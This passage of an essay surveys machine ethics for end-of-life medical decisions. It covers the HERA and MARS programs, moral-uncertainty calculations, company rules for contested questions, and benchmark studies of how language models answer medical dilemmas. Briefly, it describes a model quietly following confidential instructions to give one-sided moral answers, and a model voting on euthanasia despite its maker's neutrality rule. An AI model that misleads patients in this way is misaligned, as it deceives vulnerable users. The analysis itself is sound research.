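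HERA returns all of these verdicts, along with the conditions each action met or failed. When the principles conflict, a robot can signal uncertainty, hesitate and ask people what they think is right. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles gave different verdicts in exactly the cases people found morally difficult, so a conflict may be a useful warning sign. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) added another principle to the software, based on Kant's rule against treating people merely as means.

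The principles split over a lethal drug in the same way as over the lie. Suppose the programmer scores the patient's death at −3 and her relief at +5, and records that the drug relieves her by killing her. The utilitarian principle then favours giving it, the Pareto principle permits either choice, and double effect forbids it. If the drug is morphine, which relieves pain directly and may also shorten her life, double effect permits it. Thomas Sullivan drew much the same distinction between aiming at a death and foreseeing one. Two doctors who read HERA's output could see that they disagree about this distinction.

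They should also check how the programmer described the case. In another example, a boat will sink and drown everyone aboard unless the crew throw the heaviest person into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits this because he would die anyway, so throwing him overboard does not count as causing his death. A terminally ill woman will also die anyway, and the programmer can describe her death in two ways, both true. Double effect can permit euthanasia if the programmer records "she dies" as an event that happens with or without the drug, but forbids it if the programmer records "she dies this week" and that her death is what ends her suffering.

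*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises the related concern that people have to build HERA's causal models in advance, and that a robot can't revise them when circumstances change. Doctors who receive a briefing can inspect the model and correct it, but a robot alone with a patient would have to use the model as its programmer wrote it.

*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes MARS, a program that applies whichever moral outlook its user supplies. The user lists the values at stake and sorts them into layers, so that a value in a higher layer outweighs any number of values below it. Each action scores +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it goes against and 0 for one it doesn't affect. In one version, the program adds up each action's scores within each layer and compares the actions from the top layer down until one is ahead.

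Badea's example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs more to survive. He could take some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, without her knowledge. If Hal ranks his own life above hers, MARS recommends taking the insulin. If he puts both lives in the top layer, they cancel out, the decision depends on Carla's property rights, and MARS recommends leaving the insulin.

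Badea considers this neutrality a strength. It also means that a doctor who puts "never kill" in the top layer and a colleague who puts the patient's choice there will each get a result that matches the opinion they started with. The colleague could still learn that his values also commit him to helping the healthy Dutch widow who no longer wanted to live without her husband. If he rejects that, he has to add a value or move one to another layer. But Badea notes that MARS can also help people find an outlook that produces a desired outcome, so a doctor who had already decided could use it to make the decision look principled.

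Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Govindarajulu translate ethical theories into formal logic, so that a robot acts only on conclusions it can prove. In their part of a paper by Nallur and colleagues, they say that after considerable effort they have found the main theories to be "pairwise inconsistent", meaning that any two of them contradict each other somewhere. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that combined two such theories could prove that giving a drug was both obligatory and forbidden. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu are working on the problem, but say their solution is not yet developed enough to recommend.

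HERA avoids the contradiction by keeping its principles separate. Nallur objects that HERA leaves the choice of principle to the user, so it doesn't show what a robot would do by itself when the principles conflict. That is a fair criticism of HERA as a guide for robots that act alone, but it hardly matters if the aim is to inform a doctor.

### Averaging across theories

Other methods always produce one answer. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe ETHAN, a program for aircraft that ranks its principles, putting harm to people first, and chooses the plan that violates them least. Philosophers have a subtler method for dealing with moral uncertainty, which means being unsure which moral view is correct, as distinct from being unsure of the facts. They ask how likely each theory is to be true and how much is at stake according to each, and choose the action with the highest expected moral value:

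EV(A) = p₁ × v₁(A) + p₂ × v₂(A) + …

Here p₁ is the probability the decision-maker assigns to the first theory, and v₁(A) is the value that theory gives to action A. The other theories contribute in the same way.

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to grant a patient's request to die. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that stresses autonomy and 0.4 in one that stresses protection.

| | Grant | Refuse |
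|---|---|---|
| Autonomy theory (credence 0.6) | +10 | 0 |
| Protection theory (credence 0.4) | −20 | 0 |
| Expected moral value | −2 | 0 |
| Expected moral value with the protection theory's scale halved | +2 | 0 |

On the original scores, granting the request comes to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so she should refuse, even though she thinks the autonomy theory is more likely to be true. The method is attractive here because a modest chance of doing something terrible can be a good reason to hold back. But if she halves the protection theory's scale, granting the request comes to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, so she should grant it.

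The method gives her no rule for choosing a scale. If she halves every score in the protection theory, the actions stay in the same order, and a wrong that was three times as bad as another still is. The scale matters only when she compares the theory with a rival, and neither theory includes a rate for converting its scores into the other's.

In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), Ted Lockhart proposed to solve the problem by giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst available options. With only two options, the doctor should then always follow the more probable theory, which here means granting the request. But the method then ignores how grave a wrongful death is on the protection theory, which was the reason for considering the stakes.

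Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose the doctor could treat the patient by force, which scores −40 on the autonomy theory and −5 on the protection theory. The autonomy theory's scores now span 50 points instead of 10, so its preference for granting over refusing covers only a fifth of its range. The protection theory's preference for refusing still covers its whole range. Granting now scores 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.28, so the doctor should refuse.

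In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a different adjustment, which equalises how widely each theory's scores vary. Measuring that variation across all conceivable options would stop one extra option from changing the answer, but somebody would have to decide which options to count and how much weight to give each.

Defenders have a better reply for many practical cases, where the right action may not depend on the exact scale. Suppose the doctor could spend two weeks treating the patient's mood and breathlessness before deciding, and this option scores +6 and −2 under the two theories. Its combined score is +2.8 on the original scale and +3.2 when the protection theory's scale is halved, so it beats both granting and refusing in each case. It remains the best option unless the protection theory's scale falls below a third of its original size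 or rises above four and a half times that size.

They can also point out, correctly, that a doctor who declines to compare the theories still has to act, and will act as if she had compared them. But that is a reason for a machine to show her how the answer changes with the scale used to compare them. If it printed only "refuse", she would not see the assumption about scale behind that answer.

The credences can be just as questionable. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that learns what people value from their reactions. It assumes that if something is good, the chance of hearing praise is 80 per cent and the chance of hearing condemnation is 20 per cent, and that these figures are reversed otherwise. They tested it on a toy problem in which the robot doesn't know whether cakes or deaths are good.

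The method would work badly on a disputed question. Suppose the robot starts undecided, then hears 50 people praise assisted dying and 39 condemn it, roughly the split per 100 members in the British Medical Association's survey on prescribing. The 11 extra opinions in favour would each multiply the odds by four, leaving the robot about four million to one in favour, when such a close split should leave it unsure. The calculation treats every opinion as separate evidence about a single answer, but doctors learn from the same teachers and often disagree about values.

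### Three kinds of pluralism

Language models can describe moral disagreements without a programmer having to score each case. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways a model could serve people with different values. It could present the whole range of reasonable answers, which they call Overton pluralism after the Overton window, the range of views that people find acceptable in public debate. It could adopt a particular view when a user asks it to (steerable pluralism). Or it could give each answer as often as people in some population do (distributional pluralism).

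If asked whether doctors should be allowed to give lethal drugs to dying patients, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain the cases for and against, as well as intermediate positions, such as allowing only drugs that patients take themselves. This is closest to what a doctor needs from a briefing, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues would include answers that have suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or that a significant part of the population accepts. Both main positions on euthanasia easily qualify, but a popular mistake about what the law allows might also qualify unless the model checked the facts.

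A steerable model could defend a complete ban on killing by doctors, as Leon Kass might, and then answer as a supporter of euthanasia. An ethics committee with no palliative specialist could use it to hear an argument that none of its members would make well. A son who wanted his mother to request an assisted death could use the same feature to write her a persuasive letter.

If a distributionally pluralistic model matched the views of the British Medical Association's members, about 50 of every 100 answers would favour a law letting doctors prescribe life-ending drugs, 39 would oppose it and 11 would be undecided. This could help the association estimate how members would react to a draft policy. But the answer given to a patient seeking guidance would depend on chance, and a machine that acted on such answers would help some patients to die and turn away others with identical requests.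 The designer would also have to choose which population to match. If the model matched palliative doctors instead, about three in four answers would oppose the law.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Two of the largest AI companies have adopted something close to Overton pluralism as their default. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, uses "Should euthanasia be legal?" as its example of a moral question on which a model should generally not take a stance. The model should give relevant context, including laws, social norms and different cultural views. On topics with several perspectives, it should present the strongest arguments for each position, giving each attention in proportion to its acceptance and supporting evidence. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* on the updates of December 2025 and August 2026 list no change to this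 rule.

OpenAI makes an exception to neutrality for genocide and slavery, which its models should clearly call wrong because they violate fundamental human rights. That test works for those examples, but some opponents of euthanasia believe that euthanasia violates the right to life, and some supporters believe that banning it violates the right to choose how to die. By treating euthanasia as an open question, OpenAI has judged that neither group is so clearly right that its models should say so.

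OpenAI also forbids its models to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own. It counts selective emphasis, omitted viewpoints and refusals to discuss controversial topics as steering. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that more intelligent models will still need such rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values.

Neutrality is only a default, which users and the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can change with explicit instructions. A religious hospital could have an assistant that argues against euthanasia, and a right-to-die society could have one that argues for it. OpenAI says a model must not quietly follow such instructions in a way that misleads the user, but makes an exception for instructions marked as confidential. If the hospital marked its instructions as confidential, a patient using its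 app might mistake a one-sided answer for a balanced one. Hospitals shouldn't use that exception for moral questions.

Personal requests fall under a stricter rule that nobody can override. OpenAI's models must not encourage or enable self-harm, and should tell people at risk that they are not alone and that help exists. A woman who asks whether euthanasia should be legal would get arguments on both sides, but one who asks for a painless way to kill herself would get sympathy and a crisis line. That response is right for someone whose despair may pass, but a terminally ill patient whose doctors have already approved her assisted death might feel unheard. A model can't easily tell from a few typed lines which of these people is writing.

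Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude's position with that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across deep moral divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer its opinion on the most heated issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some users dislike the answer.

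OpenAI, in an example about affirmative action, accepts a model's reply that it has no opinions on the subject, while Anthropic lets Claude decline to share a view but acknowledge that it has one. Anthropic's version seems safer for users, because people who believe a machine has no opinions have less reason to look for a slant in its account. Both companies' documents describe what they intend, and their models may behave differently.

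### False balance

Giving two sides equal space can mislead people when the evidence favours one of them. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff showed this in *Balance as Bias* (2004), a study of how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it, although climate scientists were far less divided.

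If an opponent of euthanasia says that Oregon's assisted-dying law mainly ends the lives of the poor, or a supporter says that no patient there feels pressure from her family, a machine should point out that the evidence doesn't support the claim. It can make either correction without taking a side on whether euthanasia is right.

Balance is harder to define for the values themselves. Giving every view equal space can make a bad argument look better than it is. OpenAI gives attention partly in proportion to acceptance, which keeps eccentric views from getting half the space. But proportional space can leave little room for a good argument that few people have accepted yet. In 1961, most doctors preferred to hide cancer diagnoses from patients, so a machine that followed professional opinion would have given the case for honesty about a tenth of its answer.

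A machine could handle this better by reporting how many people hold each view separately from the arguments for it. It could say that most doctors hold a view, and then give the minority's best argument as much room as it needs. Designers would still have to exclude some views, such as the claim that disabled people's lives are worth less, and they should be open about this.

### Influence through wording

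Even a carefully balanced account can push people towards one side. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 70 per cent of Americans thought doctors should be allowed to end a terminally ill patient's life "by some painless means" if the patient and family requested it, but only 51 per cent thought doctors should be allowed to help such a patient "commit suicide". The questions describe different acts, which could explain some of the gap. But British doctors were more willing to accept prescribing lethal drugs than injecting them, the reverse of the Gallup pattern, so the word "suicide" probably explains much of the gap.

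Medical training doesn't protect doctors from such effects. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Eighteen per cent chose radiation when the results were given as chances of survival, compared with 44 per cent when the same results were given as chances of death. The wording influenced doctors about as much as patients.

A hospital could reduce the problem by asking a supporter and an opponent to each approve the machine's account of their own side before any doctor relies on it. It could also vary which side comes first. These checks would catch an unfair summary, but they would be less likely to catch a fair one that makes one side more moving.

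### When something has to happen now

A briefing on the disagreement is of little use when nobody has time to read it. Suppose a care robot finds the 84-year-old woman unconscious and not breathing, and her records contain an old, ambiguous note about resuscitation. She would die while the robot listed the arguments for following the note and for ignoring it. A robot that can start chest compressions or call an ambulance has to be ready to do one or the other before anyone has resolved the disagreement.

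Defenders of this view can answer that the machine should have a default for emergencies, such as starting resuscitation unless a clear and valid refusal is on file. Doctors with very different views about the end of life could accept this, because they can withdraw treatment later but can't bring back a patient who has died. The default still favours patients who want resuscitation over those who don't. If a patient left an unclear note that she meant as a refusal, a robot following the default could break her ribs during chest compressions and keep her alive against her wishes.

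## How current language models answer disputed medical cases

A language model given a disputed case can set out both sides, as its maker's written rules may require, or pick one. *MedEthicEval* (2025), a test based on Chinese medical ethics, separates dilemmas in which one consideration clearly takes priority from balanced ones with no obvious resolution. A model that could tell these apart would give a plain answer when the priority was clear and otherwise decline to choose, or at least warn that competent doctors disagree.

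Most tests don't make this distinction, so the evidence on whether models can recognise a contested question is indirect. It comes from how often their answers change, how confident they claim to be and whether they abstain when given the option.

### Sixty dilemmas and five models

For *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (2026), Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues wrote 60 dilemmas about clinical practice, technology, research ethics and public health. Each described a situation, typically in about 18 words, and asked whether to take a particular action. Models from five companies answered every case three times, on the setting that minimizes random variation. They had to answer yes or no, rate their confidence from 0 to 1 and give a reason.

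| Model | Answered yes | Same answer in all three runs | Median stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% | 100% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 95% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.7% | 100% | 0.80 |

Answering "yes" meant endorsing whatever the case proposed, so a low rate of "yes" answers suggests a cautious model but not necessarily a more ethical one. Only the rate for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, differed significantly from the others.

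The five models agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.55. They split in 27 of the 59 cases that all of them answered; Claude refused to answer one other case. In 13 of those 27, only Llama disagreed with the rest. The other four, all larger models, split among themselves in only 14 cases, so a hospital would have got the same answer from any of them about three-quarters of the time.

Agreement was weakest in research ethics, where the models split in seven of nine cases and kappa was 0.18, and strongest in public health, where kappa was 0.84. With so few cases in each group, the gap may be partly due to chance. Mitsuyama and colleagues also rated the cases for difficulty, and the models split about as often on the easy ones (nine of 17) as on the hard ones (four of eight). This is weak evidence against the idea that models disagree more on cases people find difficult, because only eight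 cases were hard and no trained ethicist helped with the ratings.

The models' stated confidence is not much help either. Gemini was the most confident but changed its answer between runs in six cases, while Claude was the least confident and never changed its answer. Even Claude's median confidence of 0.75 seems high for a set of dilemmas, but the prompt asked how sure the model was that its answer was correct. A doctor can be sure of her view on euthanasia while knowing that her colleagues disagree.

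The yes-or-no format and the short case descriptions also limit what the results can show. A model that would have explained both sides to a patient could not do so, and 18 words leave out most of what a doctor would want to know about a case. Mitsuyama and colleagues deliberately defined no correct answers, so their results can't show which model was right when the models split, or whether all five were right when they agreed. Models that gave the same answer could also have reasoned differently. In two of seven sampled cases where every model answered no, their main justifications differed materially. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study and may answer differently.

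### The same answer every time

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models' answers to 50 dilemmas with those of 25 American doctors. A language model drafted the cases, and doctors rejected more than half of those they reviewed. In one of the final cases, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. Her parents want every possible treatment, but several clinicians think the procedures are now disproportionate. The choice is between continuing intensive care and taking her off the ventilator and keeping her comfortable.

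In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of the doctors supported the same option. The models answered each case ten times, and a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82 per cent of the cases. Its answers were no more likely to vary when doctors were closely divided (the average correlation between variation in a model's answers and disagreement among doctors was −0.005).

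This comparison is a little unfair to the models. A doctor who considered the baby's case ten times would probably give the same advice each time, and nobody would conclude that she hadn't noticed the controversy. The models' answers also depended more on what was at stake than on the wording. When Chandak and colleagues reworded the cases for three models, answers changed less than 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the wording stayed the same. Reversing the stakes, for example by making a patient refuse the treatment she had wanted, raised the figure to 23 per cent. A doctor with firm views might respond similarly. Repeating an answer shows that a model's answer is settled, but not whether the model has identified the question as disputed.

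Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to pick an option and told ten of the models only that they were experienced physicians advising a patient. About 99 per cent of the responses still recommended one of the two options. That isn't unreasonable, since the prompt still listed both and the cases describe decisions that can't wait.

In the original test, the written answers usually covered both sides, mentioning on average about 86 per cent of the values at stake, so the models seem able to give a balanced account. But parents who are told that intensive care may save their baby and may also cause her pain have still not been told that many doctors would advise the opposite of what the model advises.

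### Offering a coin flip

*Who Gets the Kidney?* directly tested hesitation in people and language models. They had to choose which of two patients should receive a single kidney, knowing only each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependants. In one version, they could flip a coin instead. People used the coin across most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more often than the other models, though still much less often than people.

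The models may have avoided the coin flip only because the decision was a matter of life and death, so the researchers tried other ways to abstain, such as answering that both patients deserved the kidney, that the two were too similar, or that more information was needed. The wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models as a group still hardly ever abstained.

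Further training had a much larger effect. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more decisions from each person. None of the four had expressed indecision before the training, but afterwards they often did. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 66 per cent of people's decisions, up from 45 per cent.

The models were poor at predicting when a person would flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. A care robot with the same fault might call a nurse about a glass of water but handle a request to die by itself. The task may be too hard, since a small neural network trained only on these decisions did no better overall than Qwen. Three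 facts about each patient may not be enough to predict when someone will hesitate.

In another part of the study, models nearly always agreed with people when one patient was better placed in every respect. More than 90 per cent of people typically agreed with each other on these cases. On trade-offs that had divided people in earlier research, most models often preferred the patient whom the majority had rejected. A model's answers to easy cases were therefore a poor guide to how it handled controversial ones.

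### When the models agree with each other

For an earlier study, *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (2024), Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues had three models write 1,248 multiple-choice questions on medical ethics and answer all of them. The models agreed with each other 76.8 per cent of the time. Twelve doctors, who each answered a tenth of the questions, agreed with each other 55.9 per cent of the time and with the models 57.9 per cent of the time.

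Soffer and colleagues suggested that such consistent models might be useful as consultants in ambiguous cases. But language models learn from much of the same text, so agreement among three of them may come from shared sources rather than independent judgment. The doctors' disagreement may also represent an open question more accurately than the models' agreement does.

Language models can agree with each other while disagreeing with doctors. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, covering subjects such as capacity, confidentiality and refusal of treatment. Five doctors from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology agreed well on the answers, with a kappa of 0.77, and three models agreed with each other almost as well, at 0.73. But each model showed little agreement with the majority of the doctors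 until Mugu and colleagues reworked the prompts.

| Model | Matches with the doctors at first | Kappa | Matches after new prompts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 27 of 44 | 0.32 | 39 of 44 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26 of 44 | 0.14 | 40 of 44 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 0.00 | 38 of 44 | 0.73 |

In one consensus case, a nine-year-old girl breaks her elbow at school, and her teacher takes her to hospital. She needs surgery, but not urgently. Gemini wrongly answered that the surgeon could go ahead because the operation was in her interests. Its answer omitted her parents, whose consent the surgeon would need.

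The reworked prompt asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini then answered no. The new wording reveals what matters in the case, and a doctor who knew to ask that would hardly need the answer. Mugu and colleagues also adjusted their prompts until the matches stopped improving, then reported the results for the same 44 cases. The final figures show that people can steer these models towards a known answer, but not how the models would do on a new case with the same prompts.

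Results on legal capacity are more encouraging. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* reports that models agreed substantially with boards of medical experts but did less well on borderline questions of autonomy. Similarly, Marson's doctors agreed about healthy people but not about patients with mild dementia. A high average score may therefore come mostly from patients whose capacity nobody would have questioned.

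### Euthanasia, language and framing

In the study by Soffer and colleagues, which covered 52 topics, the models agreed with each other 63.9 per cent of the time on assisted suicide and euthanasia, and equally often on informed consent. Both figures were among the lowest for any topic. The models may have been less united on questions that also divide doctors, although they agreed 91.7 per cent of the time on reproduction, which is nearly as controversial. Each topic had only 24 questions, so a few different answers could have changed the figures noticeably.

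Newer models answered more uniformly in at least one informal poll. For its *AI Roundtable Debate*, the software company Opper asked six models whether euthanasia should be "completely legalized" for people with a terminal illness, for suicidal people with treatment-resistant depression, for both or for neither. All six voted to legalise it for terminal illness only. One was GPT-5.4, although OpenAI instructs its models not to take a stance by default on whether euthanasia should be legal. A single question that demands a vote is poor evidence of what these models would tell a patient, but it suggests that they may not stay neutral when given a multiple-choice question. The unanimous vote also doesn't reflect professional opinion, since more of the doctors in the British Medical Association's survey opposed letting doctors administer lethal drugs than supported it.

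Public opinion on euthanasia varies greatly between countries, and models may not reflect this. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' moral judgements with the World Values Survey, which includes euthanasia among its topics. The models made countries look more alike than they are, and generally treated behaviour as more acceptable than people did. But some of the models were old, including a version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

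A model's answer can also depend on the language of the question. *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias* (2025) put sensitive questions based on world news to several models and found significant differences between languages in nearly all cases. Some of these differences were in detail, such as shorter answers in Hindi. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) asked models playing medical experts whether medical answers should be consistent across languages. The models favoured consistency 84 per cent of the time in English, 79 per cent in Spanish and 69 per cent in German. Neither study measured whether German and English speakers would get different advice about assisted dying, but the findings give hospitals good reason to check.

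Who has to make the decision may also influence a model's answer. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 cases about rare diseases, each with two defensible options. OpenAI's GPT models had 5.7 times the odds of choosing the option that respected autonomy when a case left the decision to an individual instead of a committee. All 11 models favoured justice over the other values, choosing it in 57 to 70 per cent of the cases where it was at stake. They usually treated justice as sharing resources equally, and less often as giving priority to the sickest patients.

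Zhao and colleagues concluded that models defer to whatever values they associate with the person in charge. This may be right, but the researchers compared different cases instead of changing the decision-maker within the same case. Nearly all the cases about justice involved a committee, so the models may have rejected autonomy in committee cases because the alternative was justice, which they favored anyway. A fairer test would change only the decision-maker.

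### The ethic a model favours

These separate answers may reflect a more general pattern. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, argue that any model that gives medical or legal advice has a favoured professional ethic, whether or not anyone intended it. This ethic is the balance the model strikes when a professional duty conflicts with a more general one, as when a patient tells a doctor in confidence that he plans to hurt someone. The model learns it from professional codes, debates and examples of professional work, and its maker's later training adjusts it.

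A single case can't show where that balance lies, so Asscher and Musolesi propose giving a model a series of slightly different scenarios to find where its answer changes. In their example, the model acts as a legal adviser to a client who may be a threat to somebody. Models might differ in whether they would break confidence over a vague threat or only an imminent one.

The method would suit euthanasia well. A tester could describe a patient with clear capacity and a settled wish to die, then change only her life expectancy, from one week to six months to ten years. Two models might both support her request at one week but differ at six months. In a second series, the tester could keep her prognosis fixed and vary how many treatments she had refused. Testers would learn much more about the models this way than by asking a single question on whether euthanasia is acceptable.

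To measure how far a model is from some standard, Asscher and Musolesi suggest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match. Suppose the standard is a group of doctors who split evenly over a case. A model that recommended one option 60 per cent of the time would score about 0.02, and one that recommended it 98 per cent of the time would score about 1.27. The same measure appears in their formula for changing a model's ethic through further training:

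R = α × R(prof) − β × D

Here R(prof) rewards answers that fit the desired professional ethic, and D measures divergence from the model's existing behaviour. The weights α and β set how strongly to pursue the new ethic and how much of the old behaviour to keep. Somebody still has to choose the standard or the desired ethic, and Asscher and Musolesi accept that this choice is subjective. Their paper is conceptual, and they haven't yet tried the method on a model.

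Chandak and colleagues did measure something similar. They marked whether each option in their 50 cases promoted a value (+1), violated it (−1) or left it unaffected (0), and subtracted one option's marks from the other's. They then looked for the weights that best explained each model's choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Each d is the difference between the options on one of four values: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Each w is the weight the model seems to give that value. Suppose option 1 promotes autonomy and violates the duty to do good, while option 2 does the reverse. The differences are then +2 and −2. With weights of 1 for autonomy and 0.5 for doing good, the log-odds of choosing option 1 are (1 × 2) + (0.5 × −2) = 1, so the model would choose it about 73 per cent of the time.

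Chandak and colleagues converted the weights into shares and found that autonomy made up 43.7 per cent of the total for the doctors as a group, but only 6 to 13 per cent for four of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. The other eight models' shares were within the range of individual doctors. The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on how the cases were marked. When other doctors marked the cases again, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value. The finding about which models were furthest from the doctors held up better. The doctors were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, and may not be typical.

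A model's priorities can also change with an update. In July 2026 Chandak and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its usual answer differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases, and the share for autonomy doubled to 12 per cent. A hospital that installed the update might have changed its advice to some patients without anyone there deciding to.

Hospitals can also deliberately change which values a model emphasizes. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models different sets of ethical instructions and had other models score their answers from 0 to 2 on the same four values. The instructions mostly affected the scores for autonomy and justice. On clinical dilemmas, Yi-1.5-34B scored 1.36 for justice with no instructions, 1.70 with World Health Organization (WHO) guidance and 1.27 with a simple instruction to do no harm. The WHO guidance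 gave the best overall result for eight of the ten models, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's scores on every value. The scores measure how well an answer addressed each value, not which action it recommended, so the instructions may have changed the explanations more than the advice.

As a group, the 12 models that Chandak and colleagues tested had priorities about as varied as the doctors', but that variety does little to help a patient whose hospital uses only one of them. If she dislikes one doctor's advice, she can ask another, but asking the same model again will usually get her the same answer. By choosing a model, her hospital may have taken a side in a dispute that its own doctors haven't settled. Consulting several models might reveal the disagreement, although somebody would have to decide which ones to include. A hospital could at least put its own disputed cases to each model before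 buying one, and again after every update. The ethics committee would then know what sort of advice patients were going to get, though not which model was right.

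## Why and when a person should take over

Handing a disputed case to a person does not guarantee a better answer. Soffer and colleagues found that doctors often disagree with each other too, so what happens to a patient may depend on who is on shift. Anyone who still wants a person to decide needs a reason other than accuracy.

The usual reason for having a person take over is accountability, because somebody must be able to explain the decision and answer for it afterwards. Suppose the 84-year-old woman with heart failure receives a lethal drug, and her daughter flies home and asks why. A doctor who gave the drug could describe the conversations that convinced her, admit her doubts, apologise, and lose her licence if she acted wrongly. If a machine gave it, a language model could write the daughter a fluent explanation, perhaps a clearer one than the doctor's, but the machine would have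 no licence to lose and it would make little sense for the daughter to forgive it.

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) gives the example of Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If they don't, he will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. Adam downloads an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

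Sparrow expects readers to find Adam shallow for using an app to decide whether to let his father die, though nobody would think less of a man who used one to calculate his mortgage interest. Anyone competent could do that calculation for him, and if the app got it wrong, he could fairly say he wasn't at fault. Adam can't hand over his decision in this way. If he comes to think that letting his father die was wrong, he will feel remorse for what he himself did, however reputable the app was.

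Adam may still ask for advice, but Sparrow thinks that moral advice gets much of its weight from the person who gives it. A friend who once had to make the same decision about her own father has the standing to tell Adam things that would sound empty as printed slogans. A machine hasn't had a life like hers and can't feel remorse, so Sparrow thinks it can advise Adam only as a book can.

If this is right, even complete agreement among experts would not justify automating the decision. Even if the app's panel were unanimous, Adam would still be responsible for what happened to his father. The Andersons, by contrast, would let machines decide once ethicists agreed.

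Sparrow's example is persuasive partly because so much is at stake. A nurse who sets a robot to repeat a reminder after an hour has also delegated a small moral decision, about how much to pester someone for her own good, but few people would call the nurse shallow. The argument seems weak for minor decisions like this one, about a glass of water, even though it seems strong for a decision about a father's life.

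van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, distinguish between putting a machine in a morally charged situation and giving it a moral role. A therapy dog works among frail people whom it could hurt, and its trainers make sure that it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their example of a machine is Corti, which listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when the caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on the call, yet the operator makes the decision and keeps all the responsibility for it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see no reason why machines in medicine must go further than this, and they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics.

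They also worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will get worse at making them. The nearest evidence is about spotting growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced software that spots these growths. In colonoscopies done without the software, the doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study had no comparison group and covered only the three months before and the three months after. Spotting a growth is also not much like deciding whether to grant a request to die, so the worry about moral skill, though plausible, remains untested.

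### Whether designers can answer for the machine

Defenders of ethical machines reply that people can be accountable without making each decision. The Andersons, in their part of the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, accept that machines can't be morally responsible. They call this a good feature because the people who designed and built a machine are then to blame for its bad behaviour. Sparrow also concedes that designers or users will answer for what a machine does. Both sides therefore want a person to be responsible, but they disagree about whether that person may decide in advance for thousands of patients at once.

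Deciding in advance is good enough for a reminder. If the robot reminds a patient too often, she can complain, the company can explain the setting and a nurse can change it. Deciding in advance is much less satisfactory for a lethal drug, because the designer could tell the daughter what the rule was but not why it was right for her mother, whom the designer had never met. Sánchez adds that responsibility for AI in medicine is spread across developers, hospitals and the clinicians who use it, and each can blame the others. A hospital could prevent some of this by naming one person to answer for each kind of decision before it installs the machine.

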